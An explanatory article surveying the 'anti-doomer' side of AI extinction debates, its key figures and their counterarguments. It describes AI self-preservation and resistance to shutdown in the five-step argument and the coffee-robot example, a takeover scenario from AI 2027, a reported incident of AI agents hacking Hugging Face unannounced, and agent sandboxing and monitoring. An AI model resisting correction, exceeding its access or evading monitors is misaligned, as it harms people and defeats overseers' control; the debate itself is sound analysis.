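# The "anti-doomer" camp in AI debates: its voices, its answers to risk arguments, and why it divides opinion

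## What does "anti-doomer" mean, and what does the camp reject?

"Anti-doomer" is an informal name for someone who publicly rejects the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. The opposite is "doomer", a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks AI may well do so. The anti-doomer camp, if it is one, includes AI scientists, chip makers, investors, US officials and academic critics of the technology industry. Some of them expect AI to make the world rich, and others think the whole industry is a bubble. They all reject the extinction claim, but that is a poor guide to their other views, including those on regulation.

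### The labels

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, people used it on internet forums about peak oil, where members discussed the social collapse they expected when oil ran short. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, as one of several mocking characters with names modelled on "boomer". Both uses suggest resignation, which fits the AI debate badly, since hardly anyone in it thinks extinction is certain and not worth fighting. People in that debate apply the word both to those who think extinction plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it and to those who think it very likely. The best-known of the latter is the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the journalist Singal calls "the godfather of the 'doomer' camp" in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

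People often apply the word "doomer" to anyone who wants AI regulated. In *What the AI debate is really about*, the commentator Yglesias (2024) objected that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". The people called doomers also want different things. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported on a picnic for worried AI workers where one guest wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development, another wanted the law to treat AI companies like keepers of dangerous animals, and a third put much of her hope in better cybersecurity.

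Opponents of the people called "doomers" use the word most. TechTarget describes "doomerism" as more often a pejorative than a self-label, and quotes a source who had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Both supporters and critics of the AI industry use the word. In Salon (2024), a critic of the race to build powerful AI used it throughout and blamed "doomers" for starting the race. The essay *Some reasons to not say doomer* gives the main objections to the label: it turns a belief based on evidence into an identity, it invites people to sort themselves into tribes, and it is vague. The essay reports that a few people polled at a party gave different definitions.

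"Anti-doomer" is a rarer and looser term. Yglesias used it in 2024, and in September 2026 a conservative column in The Blaze, *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive*, described "anti-doomer rhetoric" all over the industry. In Yglesias's reading, most anti-doomers doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, is coming, and they are not optimists about AI. He thinks they therefore have the same arguments about AI that people had about social media or cryptocurrency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related but more developed view, that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet: important, slow to spread and controllable. Much of their case concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention.

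The true enthusiasts belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement which holds that faster technological progress, AI included, is good and should not be restrained. A pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and the investor Marc Andreessen became its most prominent promoter. The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. Many of EA's members and funders work on AI risk.

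### The extinction argument in five steps

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is wider and also covers permanent collapse or loss of control, though in practice many writers use the two as synonyms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this looseness among those who warn as well as among their critics. They also reconstructed the argument itself from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Their version takes the arrival of very capable AI as an assumption. With that assumption as a step of its own, the argument runs:

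1. People build AI far more capable than themselves. The blogger and psychiatrist Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, puts this without any theory of intelligence: GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and at some point the series passes human ability.
2. The goals of such a system are hard to specify. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat. A mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended is called misalignment.
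3. Most goals favour self-preservation and resources. A system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything, so almost any final goal gives it a reason to keep running, to gain resources and to protect the goal from change. Bostrom's name for this thesis is instrumental convergence.
4. Capability may rise too fast for correction. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement: AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.
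5. People cannot then regain control. They notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to switch it off or alter it. It has reason to resist (step 3), and it can foresee and counter what they try.

The five steps end at loss of control, and getting from there to everyone's death requires a further assumption. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, supplies one. In its darker ending, as the psychologist Pinker (2026) retells it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI waits until its makers believe it is safe, covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. The AI needs no malice, but it does have to consider humans a serious enough obstacle. A reader could accept all five steps and still expect AI to subjugate or neglect people instead.

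A person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster is their p(doom). The figures are scattered. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* gives a range from under 0.1% to over 90% just among "worriers", people who take the danger seriously without being sure of it. Some simple arithmetic accounts for part of the spread. Suppose someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The product is 0.8⁵, about 33%. At 50% a step it is about 3%. So two people can agree that every step is at least as likely as not and end up tenfold apart. (The sum is rough. Step 4 in particular is not strictly necessary, because a slow rise in capability helps only if people use the time.)

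The published estimates also cover different things. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity, with no date, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) reported that Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

### Misuse is a separate danger

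Franzen is not worried about AI killing everyone, but does worry that some people will use it to oppress, hurt and kill others. This misuse pathway doesn't require steps 2 to 5, because the AI does what a malicious user wants. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a system designed to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Language models might similarly give a small group the expertise to make a pathogen, while the price of made-to-order genes keeps falling.

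Many anti-doomers accept some version of this. Even Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) lists fraud, hacking and other harmful uses by bad actors as real risks, and adds that existing law already covers much of this. But people could in principle use AI to engineer a plague that kills everyone, even if no AI is out of control, so a good argument against machine takeover does not reduce the extinction risk from AI to zero.

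### From the 2010s to the 2023 statement

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the extinction argument its best-known form, and in January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter asking for research on AI's possible pitfalls. Sceptics in those years, such as Pinker in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, were arguing about machines that nobody had built. The debate drew a larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A week after GPT-4 appeared, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger systems, which more than 30,000 people signed. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The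 center wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* pointed out that no Meta executives had signed. The statement specified no mechanism and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

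### A debate with three sides

In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat. Against them stood Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun argued that AI would do enormous good and that its dangers were engineering problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and thought lost jobs and disinformation mattered more. A listener who found both persuasive but could not fit their cases together wrote *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, which proposes that the dispute has three sides: those who warn of extinction, those who stress present harms, and those who promote AI. Change the motion and the teams change too:

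| Motion, as of 2023 | Those who warn of extinction | Those who stress present harms | Those who promote AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI poses an existential threat | Yes | No | No |
| Over-regulation is a bigger danger than under-regulation | No | No | Yes |
| Human-level general AI is likely within five years | Yes | No | Yes |

In each row, a different side disagrees with the others. The anti-doomer camp combines the two sides that answer "no" in the top row, which is why its members disagree about regulation.

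The scheme is a simplification, as readers of the post told its author. Bengio worries about both extinction and who will hold power through AI. The scheme has no column for the heads of the leading AI companies, who say that AI might destroy humanity and build it anyway. Its middle group combines critics of big technology companies with writers whose main fear is China. Still, the essay *AI Risks* (2023) found much the same factions in that year's public statements, some worried about the far future, some about today's chatbots and deepfakes, and some focused on revenue.

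### Three claims that people run together

"AI will not kill us all" can mean that extinction is impossible, that it is too unlikely to guide policy, or that talking about it does harm.

Few people argue that AI doom is impossible. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator (not the computer scientist), put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with the podcast host Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He reasons that no single system can take control of the future because AI has many competing players, in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a reason to think a takeover by one AI is less likely, but it doesn't seem to justify a probability of zero, and it doesn't address a world in which many AIs compete and people lose out. He also gives a 5% chance that silicon replaces every human body by 2050, so his zero depends partly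 on what he counts as doom.

The argument that catastrophe is unlikely is more modest. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are nearly useless for policy, and that estimates should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. The essay calls that base rate only mild comfort, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a human extinction. A p(doom) estimate alone also can't determine whether a small risk should guide policy, because that depends on the downsides of the precautions too.

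Critics argue that talk of AI doom is itself harmful in several ways. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, holds that it draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, it "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", as AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) observes. The investor Garry Tan, in CMSWire's *AI doomers are finally getting some long overdue blowback*, warned of regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors, including makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, fears that such talk could contribute to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of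 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

None of these charges bears on whether the five steps are true. A correct warning can still do damage, and Abrams argues for calmer language "whether the warnings are genuine or credible". Yet speakers move between disputing the warnings and objecting to their effects, though the two claims need different evidence. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the destruction of humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and, almost immediately, complained that the idea takes attention from more important things.

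### Disagreement and dislike

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other side, as distinct from disagreement about the issue. Alexander's open letter contains both but keeps them apart. He first answers Pinker's "meaty arguments" about intelligence, then says he will move on to "directly impugning your honor". The two are harder to separate in the Townhall remarks of Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. He makes a claim about the issue when he says that predictions of AI ending humanity have no basis in technical reality, and he judges the people when he calls effective altruism a "doomsday cult", though someone could believe either without the other.

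Groups can also dislike each other when they disagree about little. People who warn of extinction and people who stress present harms both think AI companies have too few rules. In the exchanges that prompted the three-sided scheme, they begin by agreeing that the public underrates the risks of AI, but within a few sentences each accuses the other of wasting everyone's time.

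## Who are the prominent voices?

Many of the best-known anti-doomers restated their positions in September and October 2026, in response to the same events. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face without alerting anyone. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Amodei and other chief executives then called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts these events and sorts the people in the debate into about half a dozen factions. People who reject the extinction claim belong to at least three of them: the accelerationists and their allies on the "tech right", the AI ethics researchers, and the supporters of the "normal technology" view.

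### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported on 1 October that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His "zero concerns" remark, quoted in the headline, was actually about recent incidents with rogue AI agents. It is arguably the bolder claim, because those incidents happened. LeCun blames the people in charge of the agents. He says the agents that broke into Hugging Face were following instructions, and the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed".

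He spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, before he founded AMI Labs. The company works on "world models", which he describes as AI for the physical world and not for language, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. So he has a stake, though an unusual one. AMI Labs is a bet that today's language models have limits which a different design can overcome, and his doubts about those models are also his company's reason to exist. (The doubts came first. He was already voicing them at Meta.)

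LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. He also thinks the warnings about AI hurt people. In May 2026 he said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* reports his advice, which includes going to college and ignoring the heads of AI companies, since they gain from exaggerating what their products can do. Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* quotes an April post in which he told readers not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" about the labour market, and to ask economists instead. He shows no such modesty about extinction, presumably because he thinks his own expertise applies there. In the October interview he called Amodei "completely deluded" and effective altruism "super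 toxic", so some of his criticism is about people rather than the risk.

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online course company Coursera, and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 17 September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*, he acknowledged in the same interview that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks, and called for better testing and safeguards. He went further at a summit in New Delhi on 22 October, calling the claim that a company's technology could wipe out humanity "a ridiculous statement for any business to make".

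NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports two analogies from that talk. Ng compares AI to aviation, where nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly but engineers made flying quite safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process. He also compares AI to a hammer. If someone dents a wall with one, nobody blames the hammer, so he argues that the law should hold the humans who direct an AI responsible, and that companies should not escape blame by saying "my rogue AI did it". The analogies don't fit together very well. A hammer never does anything its user didn't intend, but aircraft do, which is why governments certify them and investigate crashes. Ng wants lighter regulation than that. He opposes rules that would shut out free, openly released models, which he says large developers want to suppress as competition.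 He also stands to benefit from this position, because he invests in AI start-ups and teaches people to build with AI, and cheap models help with both.

### Jensen Huang

Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most of the AI industry. In the interview behind CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He was responding to Coxon's statement that people at the leading companies believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone could agree with him about 2030 and still accept Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. But Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, recalls that in July Huang had called the whole idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", which suggests he also sees little risk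 in later decades.

On Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September, Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton himself had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess", as Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions*. Huang is right that nobody has calculated a 10% chance from data, but the same is true of a zero chance, for which his best support is a short time horizon. Like LeCun, he fears the effect of dire predictions about AI on young people, who might skip college because they expect AI to take the jobs.

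Huang also says that safety is "paramount" and that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". On 28 September Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts. OpenShell runs an AI agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, tools, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate Nvidia processors, and the company says it can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had used it early on. Hong notes that Nvidia gains either way, because both fast AI development and the monitoring of agents sell chips.

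Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that Huang wants governments to apply existing laws to AI rather than write new ones. At a G20 event in September, Huang asked them to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave theoretical harm alone. He compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced, though seat-belt laws and crash tests contributed to that. He and Amodei have quarrelled in public over job losses and over US limits on chip exports, which cost Nvidia sales.

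### Marc Andreessen and the investors

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies. His best-known statements date from 2023. In the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he called fears of extinction overblown and argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, and wanted to counter this with existing law and better defensive AI. His greatest fear was that China would win the AI race. In the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", later that year, he listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. He has also compared AI regulation to Prohibition, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, which carries a New York Times guide to the dispute.

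His firm, the investor Ron Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together supplied more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who oppose AI regulation. The fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to filings reviewed by Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

The investor Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small firms cannot absorb the cost of safety rules, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. Steve Eisman, an investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the whole "Terminator thing is garbage", but he is not an AI enthusiast. He thinks AI companies have no lasting protection against competitors and are nervous about it.

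### Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the Beff Jezos account that announced effective accelerationism in 2022. He was anonymous until Forbes identified him in December 2023. He now heads Extropic, a start-up that designs low-energy chips for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the faster AI development he advocates.

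Many more people share the movement's optimism than its doctrine. According to Texas Public Radio, followers expect AI to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work. The doctrine, which Verdon and a few others wrote down in 2022, draws on physics. It treats life and civilisation as structures that arise because they are good at using up energy, and concludes that people should help intelligence to grow and spread. It also disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life, which may make it less reassuring than Huang's zero to readers mainly concerned with human survival. In interviews since his unmasking, Verdon has warned that fear of AI will hand control of it to a few companies and governments, and said he would rather see many AI systems in competition.

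The tech right overlaps with e/acc but is more nationalist. Its members want the United States to dominate AI, whereas an accelerationist like Verdon has no obvious reason to care which country leads. The tech right opposes regulation partly because it expects regulation to let China overtake the United States.

### David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan

Sacks is an investor and a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017. Trump chose him in December 2024 as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He left that post in March 2026, when he reached the limit of 130 working days a year for special government employees, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. In September, after Coxon's resignation, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic". He holds AI developers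 responsible for making their technology safe, according to that report, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks replied that the AI companies set the frontier themselves. He has also suggested that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

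Sacks wants light federal rules and opposes the spread of state AI laws. He worries that voluntary checks will become a licensing system. In spring 2026 the administration drafted an order that would let the government examine powerful models before release. Sacks, who had already left his post, persuaded Trump to delay it. The version Trump signed in June gives the government access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier plan. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* observes that former officials like him keep their influence but are no longer bound by government ethics rules.

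Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until the end of June 2026. He is included here more for his policy work than for anything he has said about extinction. He was an architect of the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation and more data centres, and he helped write an executive order that limits the states' power to regulate AI. He wasn't against all oversight. He had a part in the May agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI gave the government early access to their models for security checks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. Sacks said Krishnan would keep advising the White House from outside. By October he was raising a fund of about $500 million to invest in AI companies, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser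 Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.

### Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Melanie Mitchell

Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay objects to both utopian and dystopian visions because both treat AI as something like a separate species. The two have had to explain the word "normal" ever since. In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan insisted that "we're not AI skeptics". He also called existential threats a valid worry and was glad that people were researching them. He disagrees about timing, expecting decades where others expect months or years.

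That makes their place in the camp doubtful. They have never put the probability of extinction at zero, as Huang has. They object to using such probabilities in policy, and called them too unreliable for the purpose in a July 2024 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor, *At a glance*. Narayanan has also qualified his view, saying in Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

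In November 2026 they announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, which will study that possibility among others. AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* explains its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. In this view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, and those critics put all their effort into slowing the technology. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to keep professions and institutions as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, if clinical trials hold up new cures more than a lack of drug ideas does, the useful question is how to make trials faster without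 making them unsafe.

They base their policy on the assumption that AI will keep improving quickly and that very capable models will be widely available. People who warn of extinction might share that assumption. Since users can undo the safety training of an open-weight model, Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on that training, or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want better monitoring and control of AI systems, better protection for likely targets such as power grids, and above all resilience, which means limiting the damage when defences fail. They also have a stake in the debate as public intellectuals. They have a new organisation to build, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) they announced a book on the subject for 2027.

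Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the 2023 Munk Debate, is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how well machines form concepts and analogies, and she has no AI company to promote. In 2024 she still thought human extinction from AI was very unlikely. Besides the job losses and disinformation she raised in the debate, she worries that people are too ready to trust systems that understand less than they seem to. She has argued for stricter and more open testing of what AI can do, which would help settle the question either way.

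### Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Émile Torres

These three are critics of the AI industry and would object to being grouped with Andreessen. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which relies on grants rather than AI sales. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with her. They are concerned about harms that already exist: biased facial recognition and hiring software, surveillance, the treatment of workers, the environmental impact of data centres, and the power of a few companies.

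After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in its March 2023 open letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors published a reply asking for regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic text and images. They also objected to the letter's references to powerful digital minds. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of an AI paradise and warnings of an AI apocalypse as two versions of the same hype.

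Torres, a philosopher who published a history of ideas about human extinction in 2023, fits the camp badly. Torres and Gebru argued in 2024 that the ideologies behind both the race to build general AI and the fear of it have a common root in eugenics, which is an attack on the people who warn of extinction. But in the same paper they called the attempt to build such a system inherently unsafe, since nobody can test a machine that has no defined purpose. Torres has since warned that some influential people in Silicon Valley would accept or even welcome the replacement of humans by digital successors. Torres therefore doesn't dismiss extinction, but distrusts the movement that warns of it. Torres also wants companies to stop trying to build general AI, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

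### Where they contradict each other

They disagree most about whether AI is powerful. Huang and Andreessen depend on AI being powerful. LeCun told Axios that it is "just another set of tools", no different in kind from earlier technologies, and Bender thinks much of the industry is a con. These differences affect how they can answer the extinction argument. Someone who thinks machines are nowhere near human ability can reject step 1, the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Huang, who expects AI to keep improving fast, has to dispute a later step, and mostly trusts engineers to solve the problems in time.

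LeCun and the White House agreed that AI would not end humanity, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's Mythos model was dangerous at all. In April 2026 Anthropic held the model back because of what hackers could do with it. LeCun called the episode "BS from self-delusion". By June, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had become worried enough about Mythos and similar models that some in the administration were rethinking the hands-off approach of Sacks and Krishnan.

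The camp's views on regulation cover nearly the whole range. Andreessen opposes almost all of it. Huang is content with existing law, Sacks favors a light federal standard, and Ng wants courts to pursue people who misuse AI. Gebru and Bender want binding duties on AI companies, and Torres wants their central project to end. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions need serious reform, but they also complain about rules that protect the status quo, citing resistance to self-driving cars that they say are safer than human drivers. The accelerationists and the ethics researchers both accuse people who warn of extinction of serving the largest companies, but they draw opposite conclusions. Tan wants fewer rules so that small firms can compete, while Gebru wants more rules to restrain large firms.

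There is more agreement on open-weight models, though for different reasons. LeCun and Ng both signed a 2023 statement, organised by the software foundation Mozilla, in support of openness as a route to safer AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the real danger is AI in the hands of a few companies, and that broad access is the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor are less enthusiastic, and treat the spread of open models as a fact that society has to defend itself against. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test a general-purpose system for safety, an openly released one is no safer than a secret one, and arguably less safe, because nobody can recall it.

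The nationalists have taken conflicting positions on China. The tech right usually argues against regulation on the grounds that it would let China catch up. Yet Sacks, as AI czar, presided over a loosening of limits on AI chip sales to China, a change in which Huang had a strong commercial interest.

### Who has moved since 2023?

LeCun and Ng have changed the least. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told Bloomberg in 2026 the same thing he told a US Senate forum in 2023. This could be steadiness or a failure to update on three years of rapid progress, and the statements alone don't show which.

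Narayanan and Kapoor have moved further, at least in emphasis. In 2024 they published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that do not work, and their newsletter had the same name until September 2025. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They haven't conceded that such self-improvement is close. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But experiments could now change how far they disagree with people who warn of extinction.

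Zuckerberg has retreated a little on openness, signalling that Meta may not openly release its most powerful future models. He still thinks competition and legal liability give companies enough reason to build safely.

Altman was never a full member of the camp, though he has sometimes shared its views. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, but by mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after his company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down. His colleague Brockman had by then helped fund the campaign against AI regulation. Musk has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10% to 20%. He signed the pause letter, then founded the AI company xAI and spent heavily to elect Trump. In September 2026 he posted that "Dario is right" about slowing down. None of the leading anti-doomers in the table has made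 a comparable switch since 2023.

| Who | Post and stake, late 2026 | On extinction | Main worry | Wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | Not worried "at all" (Oct 2026) | Regulatory capture; frightened teenagers | Open models; better-designed systems |
| Andrew Ng | DeepLearning.AI; start-up investor | "Ridiculous" (Oct 2026) | Cyberattacks; rules against open models | Engineering fixes; human liability |
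| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia; sells AI chips | "0% chance" by 2030 (Sept 2026) | Fear of AI; rogue agents | Existing law only |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz; invests in AI | Overblown (2023) | China; regulation | Almost no new rules |
| Guillaume Verdon | Head of Extropic; AI chips | No reason to slow down (since 2022) | Control by a few | Many competing AIs |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of Trump's science council; investor | Fears are "a panic" (Sept 2026) | Licensing by stealth; state laws | Light federal rules |
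| Sriram Krishnan | Raising an AI fund | Known for policy, not for a stated view | US dominance in AI | Fewer rules; voluntary checks |
| Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Princeton; STABL; a book due in 2027 | Valid worry, but no basis for policy (2024–26) | Weak institutions and defences | Resilience; reform |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | "Very unlikely and speculative" (2024) | Disinformation; misplaced trust | Stricter testing |
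| Timnit Gebru | Head of a grant-funded institute | A distraction (since 2023) | Bias, surveillance, labour | Duties on AI companies |
| Emily Bender | University of Washington; author | A form of hype (2025) | The same, and synthetic text | Disclosure and labelling |
| Émile Torres | Philosopher and author | Takes it seriously; distrusts those who warn of it | People who welcome digital successors | An end to the race |

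## Would an AI seek power, and could people stop it?

Three steps of the extinction argument concern goals and control: people find it hard to specify what they want from an AI (step 2), most goals give it a reason to protect itself and gain resources (step 3), and people cannot regain control once it resists (step 5). Anti-doomers answer all three, but often in a sentence or two of an interview, which leaves some premises unstated. LeCun's reply is the easiest to examine, because in 2019 he had to defend it on Facebook against people who knew the subject as well as he did.

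### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

LeCun (2019), in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that people mix up intelligence with the drive to dominate. With what LeCun added on Facebook, the argument runs:

1. The drives to survive and to dominate come from evolution, not from intelligence.
2. AI never had to evolve, so it has only the objectives that engineers give it.
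3. Competent engineers will build safeguards into those objectives and correct any mistakes.
4. Therefore AI will not try to take power unless someone designs it to.

Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the best plan for fetching coffee always includes pressing the button.

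Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing gives a higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero. This is true even if nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. So premise 1 may be true, but it doesn't help much, because self-preservation can come from the task.

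Zador and LeCun objected to the set-up. Zador thought that killing people was an odd and risky way to get coffee, since they might retaliate or build guard robots. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which works but is hardly the natural answer. LeCun said that you would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Both objections can be added to the calculation. If attacking the human fails with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot presses only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If engineers subtract a penalty *c* for harming people, pressing is worth 1 − *c*, and a large enough penalty stops the robot from pressing, so LeCun is right that one extra term fixes the example.

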